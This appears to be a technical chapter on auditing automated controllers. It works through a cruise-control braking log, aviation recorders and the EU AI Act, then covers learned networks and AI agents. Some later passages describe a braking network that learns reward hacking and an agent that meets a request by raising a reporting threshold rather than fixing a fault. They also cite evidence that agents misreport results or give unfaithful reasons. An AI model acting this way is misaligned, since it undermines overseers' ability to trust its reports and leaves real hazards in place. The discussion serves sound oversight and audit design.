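| Parts | Serial numbers of the car, radar and control unit |
| Purposes | Hold 110 km/h, set by the driver at 13:41; keep a safe gap |
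| Limits | Gap at least 1.8 seconds; braking at most 3.0 m/s² |
| Rule R1 | With no vehicle ahead, hold the set speed |
| Rule R2 | With a vehicle ahead and a gap under 1.8 seconds, brake up to the limit |

The second part records the event itself. Braking is in m/s², with the request first and the measured deceleration second.

| Time | Mode and rule | Object used or rejected | Gap | Speed | Braking | Driver |
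|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.0 | Holding speed, R1 | Object 7 at 61 m, rejected as overhead | None | 110 km/h | 0 / 0 | No action |
| 14:02:08.0 | Keeping a gap, R2 | Object 7 at 30 m, used as vehicle in lane | 1.0 s | 110 km/h | 3.0 / 0 | Alert and outline shown |
| 14:02:08.6 | Keeping a gap, R2 | Object 7 at 12 m, used as vehicle in lane | 0.4 s | 109 km/h | 3.0 / 2.9 | No action |
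| 14:02:09.0 | Holding speed, R1 | Object 7 lost | None | 105 km/h | 0 / 2.9 | No action |
| 14:02:09.6 | Holding speed, R1 | None | None | 100 km/h | 0 / 0 | Pressed accelerator |

The auditor can follow the same links as in the earlier gantry example, now checking logged values along the way. The car braked because rule R2, which serves the safe gap (FP2), was active and the gap was 1.0 second, below the 1.8-second limit.

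To find out how the controller arrived at that gap, the auditor compares the logged distances. The radar's distance to the object fell from 61 to 30 metres in one second, which matches the car's speed of 110 km/h (about 31 metres per second), so the object was standing still. A second later the car passed the object's position without hitting anything, so no vehicle was in the way, and the tracking software (PF2) had been right to reject the object as overhead before it changed the classification. The engineers now know to look for what made the software reclassify it between 61 and 30 metres.

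Whether the controller stayed within its limits depends on the level of the hierarchy at which it is judged. At the physical function level, the braking was within limits. The controller never requested more than 3.0 m/s², and the brakes delivered within 0.1 m/s² of the request after their half-second delay. But the controller's purpose was to hold 110 km/h, and the car slowed to 100 km/h on an open road. A manufacturer could truthfully report that every command was within limits, even though a driver who was nearly hit from behind would be right to report that the system had failed.

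The log also helps the auditor judge the driver fairly. The display showed an alert and outlined the object at 14:02:08.0, and the driver pressed the accelerator 1.6 seconds later. The braking had ended by then, so the driver could hardly have prevented it.

Object 7 is still unidentified. The distances show that it was stationary and not in the car's path, so it could have been a gantry or a roadside sign. The auditor would need a camera image or a site visit to identify it.

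### What a log of commands leaves out

Suppose the controller had stored only its commands.

| Time | Command |
|---|---|
| 14:02:08.0 | Brake at 3.0 m/s² |
| 14:02:09.0 | Stop braking |

An auditor can't even tell from this record whether there was anything to brake for. A motorcycle that cut in 30 metres ahead and moved out again after a second could have produced the same two lines. The braking could therefore be a fault for the manufacturer to correct, or it may have protected somebody.

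Logging more commands would not help, however precise the log. The same problem arose near Amsterdam. Throttles closing at the start of a descent are consistent with a normal approach from above the path, so for over a minute a log of throttle positions would have looked much like a healthy aircraft's. An operator could tell the two apart only from the left altimeter's height and the mode.

### Continuous and event-triggered recording

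A continuous recorder stores values at regular intervals, while an event-triggered recorder stores them only when a condition is met, such as hard braking.

Recording numbers continuously takes little storage. Thirty values of four bytes each, stored ten times a second, come to about 4.3 megabytes an hour, whereas ten camera images a second at 100 kilobytes each fill 3.6 gigabytes an hour (all figures are illustrative). A manufacturer can therefore record most of the register continuously but has to be selective about images.

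A continuous recorder overwrites its oldest data when its memory fills up. The 737's flight data recorder covered the accident flight and the nine before it. On two of those nine earlier flights, the autothrottle had also entered the landing mode because of a false height. To find out how common the underlying fault was, investigators needed data from a second recorder, which airlines use for monitoring and which does not have to survive a crash. It covered 1,143 flights over ten months, and the two altimeters had disagreed on 148 of them, or about one in eight.

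A continuous recorder can also miss what happens between samples. The gantry event lasted about a second, so a recorder sampling once a second might have kept only one row of it and missed the earlier rejection of object 7.

Event-triggered recording misses anything its designer did not define as an event. The autothrottle's error memory, for example, recorded only faults in the autothrottle, and the fault was elsewhere. Pilots' reports have a similar weakness, because they depend on somebody noticing a problem and thinking it worth writing down. The Dutch Safety Board found that pilots had reported only a small part of the 148 false height readings. Some had been too high to appear on the display. The crews of the two earlier landing-mode flights had not reported the problem, because it had not come back on the return flight or they could not reproduce it on the ground.

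Missed hazards are even harder to capture. If the radar misses a motorcycle, the controller doesn't brake for it, so a log triggered by braking doesn't record the event.

The hierarchy can supply better triggers. Instead of waiting for a component to report a fault, the recorder can save data when

- a purpose goes outside its limit, such as a car slowing on an open road;
- the two ends of a link disagree, such as braking requested and braking achieved;
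- two sources for the same item disagree;
- the operator overrides the controller, or acts while it is doing nothing.

The last would catch many missed motorcycles, because the driver brakes hard while the controller is still holding speed. The third would probably have caught the faulty altimeter. Later 737 software compares the two radio heights and is meant to block the landing mode if they differ by more than 20 feet. A recorder that applied the same threshold whenever the aircraft was low enough for the altimeters to work could have saved an entry shortly after take-off from Istanbul, when the false readings began.

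These triggers still depend on what the analyst put in the hierarchy. A sensible compromise is to record the numbers continuously for as long as memory allows, and to keep the data from around each trigger for longer, with images. This saved copy should start perhaps 30 seconds before the trigger, or it will omit the cause. The recorder should also keep a few randomly chosen minutes of ordinary driving and a running count of how often the car has braked. Without the count, an auditor who finds 40 false alarms in a year can't tell whether they came from 50 braking events or 50,000.

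### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes general duties to keep logs and provide for human oversight. The table summarises the adopted 2024 text of the three articles most relevant to controllers that count as high-risk AI systems.

| Article | Main requirement | Does it require reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Not expressly |
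| 14 | People can oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and stop it | It requires enough understanding to interpret the output, but not a stored reason for each action |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | No |

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

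These articles are unlikely to apply directly to adaptive cruise control, because the Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own legislation. The manufacturer has to check the rules on vehicle data recorders in each country where it sells the car. A recorder that stores data only after a collision would hold nothing about the gantry, whatever those rules require.

In aviation, a system can satisfy a requirement about events while leaving the reasons obscure. The American certification criteria require failure warnings to be timely, obvious, clear and unambiguous. The Dutch Safety Board found that the 737's low-speed warnings came on time and in the prescribed way. But none of them pointed to the left altimeter, and the landing gear warnings caused by the altimeter had several possible explanations.

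A manufacturer that wants its logs to support an audit will therefore have to record more than Article 12 expressly demands. The additional cost is small if the controller already calculates the reason. "Object 7, used as vehicle in lane" takes up only a few more bytes than "object 7". (Explanations that a learned model generates about its own output are a different matter, since they may not describe what actually produced the output.)

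The manufacturer may also want to keep its logs beyond the six-month minimum. The record that revealed 148 false heights went back ten months, and an airline that deleted its data after six months would have lost about 40% of it.

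## Controllers that learn or change after release

The cruise control could log rule R2 by name because an engineer had written that rule. The hierarchy also depends on the people who designed each function, because they can say what it is for. If a manufacturer trains a controller from data, nobody writes the control rule, so the analyst has no designer to ask about it.

### A braking rule that nobody wrote

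Suppose the manufacturer replaces the cruise control's braking rule with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers. The network receives the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, and it outputs a braking request. The radar, the tracking software and the rule for engine power stay the same. The developers train the network in a simulator that scores each drive, and a training program keeps changing the numbers in whatever way raises the score.

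The developers want a safe gap and a comfortable ride. They deduct one point for every second the gap is below 1.8 seconds and four points for every second of braking. If a car cuts in at the same speed and leaves a gap of 1.4 seconds, the network can restore the gap by braking gently for three seconds. The gap stays too short for about four seconds, so the network loses 16 points. If it does nothing and the other car moves away after ten seconds, it loses only 10. If cars in the simulator usually leave that soon, training will favour a network that waits. On a real motorway the other car may stay in the lane for half an hour, and the network may follow it at 1.4 seconds the whole time.

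"Keep a safe gap" (FP2) still correctly records what the developers wanted, but it no longer describes what the car does. The analyst should therefore enter the score and the simulator's traffic beside the purpose. People chose both, so people can explain them. An auditor who reads them together could work out why the car follows too closely.

The middle levels are harder to repair. In the old software, a few lines of code set whether the speed or the gap took priority (GF3). The network may have no separate part that does this. An analyst can list the network's parameters, but can explain why they are there only by saying that they led to a higher score.

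| Entry | With the network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FP1, FP2. Hold the speed, keep a safe gap | Survive as intentions | Only tests show whether the car achieves them |
| AF2. The distance changes at the difference in speeds | Survives | Physics has not changed |
| AF2. The gap should be at least 1.8 seconds | Survives as a criterion; a guess about the network | The figure is in the score, and perhaps nowhere in the network |
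| GF1, PF1, PF2, F1. Radar and tracking | Survive | Engineers designed them and have not changed them |
| GF3. Give priority to the speed or the gap | Guess | The network may not do this as a separate step |
| PF3. Select the mode, request engine power | Survives | Still written code |
| PF3. Request braking | Test only | Nobody wrote the rule |
| GF2 to AF2. Braking restores the gap | Test only | Depends on what the network requests |
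| F2. Control unit | Survives | Needs the network's version as well as the software's |

Entering "neural network" once and linking it to every function it might serve would satisfy all the structural checks, but many traces of a braking fault would end at that one entry.

### The same parts after retraining

After a designed change, the analyst starts from the items the engineer altered. Retraining a network changes only its numbers, usually most of them, and leaves its inputs, output and place in the control unit the same. Suppose the developers retrain the network with more data from town traffic. It now brakes sooner behind buses, as they intended, but later behind slow lorries on motorways, which nobody checked. The parts, links and purposes in the hierarchy are the same as before.

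The network therefore needs its own entry, with its version, training data and score. After each retraining, every "test only" row lacks evidence until somebody repeats the tests. If the network keeps learning while people drive, two cars of the same model may behave differently, and the manufacturer has to store a copy of each car's network along with its log.

### Documenting the limits around the network

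Engineers can surround the network with ordinary code and document that code. For example, a limiter could cap braking at 3.0 m/s². A separate guard could calculate the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision, and take over if this reaches 2.5 m/s² and the network is requesting less. For the lorry in the earlier example, with a closing speed of 15 m/s and a half-second brake delay, the guard would act at 52.5 metres whatever the network had learned. An engineer wrote the guard for a reason, so an auditor can trace it like any other function.

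The guard does not respond to the car that cuts in. Both cars are travelling at the same speed, so the required deceleration is zero and the short gap can continue indefinitely. The team could add a rule that the gap must return to 1.8 seconds within ten seconds. But with enough such rules, it would have written a new braking rule by hand and would have to reconsider whether it needed the network. The guards also rely on the same radar as the network, so a false distance reading can cause errors in both.

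Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, apply similar reasoning to drone traffic. The limits of the work domain bind people and machines alike, so a display of those limits can give both a common ground. One example is a drone's remaining range, drawn as an area on the map. If the drone is at A, its destination is at B and it can still fly a distance L, any point P on its route must satisfy

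AP + PB ≤ L

The points a vehicle can pass through and still reach its destination within its remaining range fill an ellipse. For example, with 3 km to go and 5 km of range, a detour to a point 2 km to the side of the halfway mark uses exactly 5 km. To reject a route that leaves the ellipse, a supervisor doesn't need to know whether a person, a hand-written algorithm or a neural network proposed it. The supervisor can't tell from the ellipse why the planner preferred one permissible route to another.

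Zou and Borst designed twenty items of information for drone traffic supervisors and asked air traffic controllers and drone experts about them. The respondents considered transparency essential, especially when automation fails. In normal operation, they generally preferred information about the traffic operation to information about the algorithm's inner workings. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would supervise better with this information.

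### Documenting the people and machines around it

In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), Naikar and colleagues criticise models that pair one person with one machine and one task, and propose analysing the whole work system instead. A work domain analysis makes no assumption about whether a person or a machine does the work, so a learned component need not change the analysis.

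Their hypothetical example is ambulance dispatch. A program finds the fastest route to an emergency. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour, but the driver sees a way around the blockage through a golf course. The program recalculates the directions. To judge the result, an auditor needs to know which roads were passable, where the ambulances were and how urgent the case was, all of which an analyst can document without examining the program's internal workings.

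For the cruise control, this approach preserves the hierarchy of the car in traffic. It can also include people whom the controller's own hierarchy leaves out, such as the team that set the four-point penalty, because Naikar and colleagues allow the analysis to cover a machine's original designers. But an auditor who asks why the car followed at 1.4 seconds can still trace the decision only as far as the network.

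The paper also explains why having a person approve decisions may not compensate. A learned system can perform poorly under distribution shift, when conditions differ statistically from its training data. It can also produce solutions that people can't judge in time. Some Go and chess grandmasters could not tell whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. In a military transport study the paper cites, changing circumstances had usually made the machine's proposed schedules obsolete. Planners considered a wider range of solutions when they could adjust the settings and add their own options.

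Naikar and her co-authors acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated cognitive work analysis for designing human-AI systems that reorganise themselves, and that its treatment of "intelligent" machines needs more work. Analysing a whole work system also takes a lot of effort. They suggest trying coarser analyses, because one of their aircraft projects seemed to depend more on the general picture than on the details. A coarser analysis may suit a designer, but an auditor tracing the gantry fault needs enough detail to tell the radar from the tracking software.

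### Behavioural tests as evidence of performance

Tests can fill in the performance values for a learned function even when nobody can describe its process. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, describes an agent trained to recommend turns and altitude changes in a simulation of London's en route airspace, built with data from over 20 million flights. The agent then completed a simulated qualification that was adapted from the methods of NATS, the British air traffic service, and included people in the assessment.

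The braking network is small enough for a more thorough test that tries every combination of inputs. With 41 values for the car's speed, 76 for the distance and 61 for the closing speed, there are 190,076 combinations, which a computer that tries a thousand a second will finish in just over three minutes. After each retraining, the team can list every combination in which the new network brakes less than the old one, which would reveal the later braking behind lorries. A network that takes camera images has far too many possible inputs for this.

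The comparison also covers only single moments, whereas following too closely is a problem that develops over time. The team needs complete drives to detect it, and can test only a sample. If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

or roughly p = 3/n. After 3,000 perfect tests with cars cutting in, the network might still fail once in a thousand times. If a million cars each meet one such situation a day, that allows up to a thousand failures daily.

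Even this figure holds only if the tests resemble real traffic. If the other car in the tests always leaves within ten seconds, and the gap is allowed ten seconds to recover, a network that just waits will pass all 3,000 tests.

### Explanations as evidence of process

Interpretability research studies how a trained model produces its output. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to choose routes around no-fly zones in a simplified setting. They used a saliency map to show which inputs most influenced the agent's decisions, and they describe the approach as preliminary.

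Suppose a similar map for the cruise control suggests that the network relies heavily on distance and hardly at all on closing speed. An auditor can check this by changing one input at a time. At 60 metres and 110 km/h, the network requests 1.0 m/s² of braking when the closing speed is 5 m/s and 1.1 m/s² when it is 15 m/s. The car needs about 0.2 m/s² in the first case and 2.1 m/s² in the second. The map helped the auditor choose what to test, and the experiment showed that the network will brake too weakly for a slow lorry. The auditor can record this in the hierarchy as a tested statement about PF3, valid for that version of the network. The finding still doesn't identify a function that training gave to any particular part of the network.

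Such explanations probably suit auditors better than operators. In a trial that Zou and Borst summarise, air traffic controllers could see the proposed solution alone, a map of the options the algorithm had explored, or a step-by-step account. They preferred the solution alone because of time pressure, but thought the explanations would help during initial training.

A model that works in language can also state its reasons, which look much more like the entries in a hierarchy. Drawing on other researchers' studies, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these reasons may not reflect what drove the model's actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. They also cite evidence that experienced programmers treat an AI system's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. An auditor should log stated reasons, since they can suggest what to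 check, but should mark any link based on them as inferred.

### When the division of labour shifts

The layered model can give each of cruise control's three modes its own set of marks, but other systems have no fixed list of modes. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats autonomy as a continuum from full human control to full AI control, and a system may move along it as conditions change. If either a person or a machine can handle each of twelve items, there are 4,096 ways to divide them, which is too many to draw a hierarchy for each.

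Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, propose a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which records who could do each piece of work. It would need only twelve entries here. Their evidence comes from field studies of human teams. On aircraft carriers, junior personnel with the right information make critical decisions during complex operations without waiting for approval, despite a strict formal hierarchy. Fire crews shift authority to whoever has the relevant expertise, and surgical teams redistribute tasks when complications arise. Naikar and Elix say researchers still have to validate the approach and establish whether it is feasible in industry.

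An auditor can use such a diagram to check whether the person or machine in control was eligible to be, but needs the log to find out who or what was in control at a given time. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that everyone an intervention affects should be able to tell when it begins and ends. Endsley's mistake about whether her Tesla's cruise control was still on shows why this matters. The log therefore needs to record, for each handover, both when control changed and when the display announced it.

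Lundberg, Arvola and Lundin Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, offer a way to draw this record by placing each perception, decision and action on a timeline, at one of six levels from framing the situation down to physical objects. In their simulated example, an operator adds two planned delivery services to a map at 13 seconds. Three seconds later the operator sees that the routes cross, decides that the services could conflict, and then inspects the plan for each. The timeline shows that a person decided what kind of problem this was. For a system whose division of labour shifts, it could also show that a program that began by adjusting altitudes later decided which service mattered more.

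The researchers developed their scenarios in a workshop with four people and assessed one scenario in a second workshop with five. Most of the participants came from air traffic control. The researchers left out the automation's internal mechanisms, so the timeline can't explain a learned decision. They also assumed that the automated systems would pursue people's goals and have none of their own.

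### Agents that choose their own sub-goals

That assumption is less reliable for AI agents, programs that receive a task and choose their own steps and tools. Their sub-goals appear only when they run. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers deliberately make agents flexible, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. Thorough testing also costs more than most organisations that deploy agents can afford.

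Suppose the car manufacturer asks an agent to reduce the number of false braking reports. The agent could correct the tracking software, or it could make cars report only the harshest braking. Either change would satisfy the request as worded, but only the first would make the cars safer.

The analyst can document the task's purpose and constraints at the top of the hierarchy and the agent's tools and permissions at the bottom, but the middle levels have to come from a record of each run.

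| Sub-goal | Why, according to the agent | What the tools recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Find the commonest cause | Needed before making a change | Read 400 reports |
| Remove minor reports | Makes serious faults easier to see | Raised the reporting threshold from 1 to 2 m/s² |

The reason in the second row sounds sensible, but the recorded action shows that the number of reports will fall even if the cars brake for just as many gantries. The auditor should take the last column directly from the tools, because agents can invent tools, use real ones with the wrong settings or misreport the results.

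Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute for this record. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The hierarchy can help limit these requests. For example, the manufacturer could require approval only for actions that affect a purpose, a safety limit or how either is measured. Changing the reporting threshold would then need approval, but reading 400 reports would not.

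### Applications in 2025 and 2026

Recent applications of cognitive work analysis to AI systems have more often been proposals than trials. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) use the method to find where in a human-agent team an agent has a choice of action, and where responsibility for the consequences might lie.

In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) examine a human-agent team in a highway maintenance case study. They conclude that the AI system is more than a tool at the physical form level, because it operates at the physical and generalized function levels in ways that influence the values above them. Since responsibility can't rest with the AI system, people need new tasks. Traffic managers might take on maintenance scheduling, or highway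 engineers might need to work with the system and confirm its schedule. The abstract mentions no test with highway staff. Such a test would need to show whether the engineers had time to check each schedule or soon began confirming schedules out of habit.

Figueiredo (2025), in *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, went further towards a working design. She studied 23 Brazilian children, parents and teachers over seven weeks, and used cognitive work analysis to map how the children used assistants such as Siri for schoolwork, discovery and entertainment. From this she wrote structured prompts that make a language model guide a child with questions, much as parents do with homework. In 1,200 simulated exchanges, none of which involved a child, the prompts improved the number, depth and diversity of the model's questions compared with an unstructured prompt.

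Older research on automation can't fully make up for the missing trials. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that the classic findings from that research came only from trained operators in bounded domains, while generative AI serves untrained users in every domain. The findings are therefore a better guide to how a highway engineer checks a schedule than to how a ten-year-old uses a phone for homework help.
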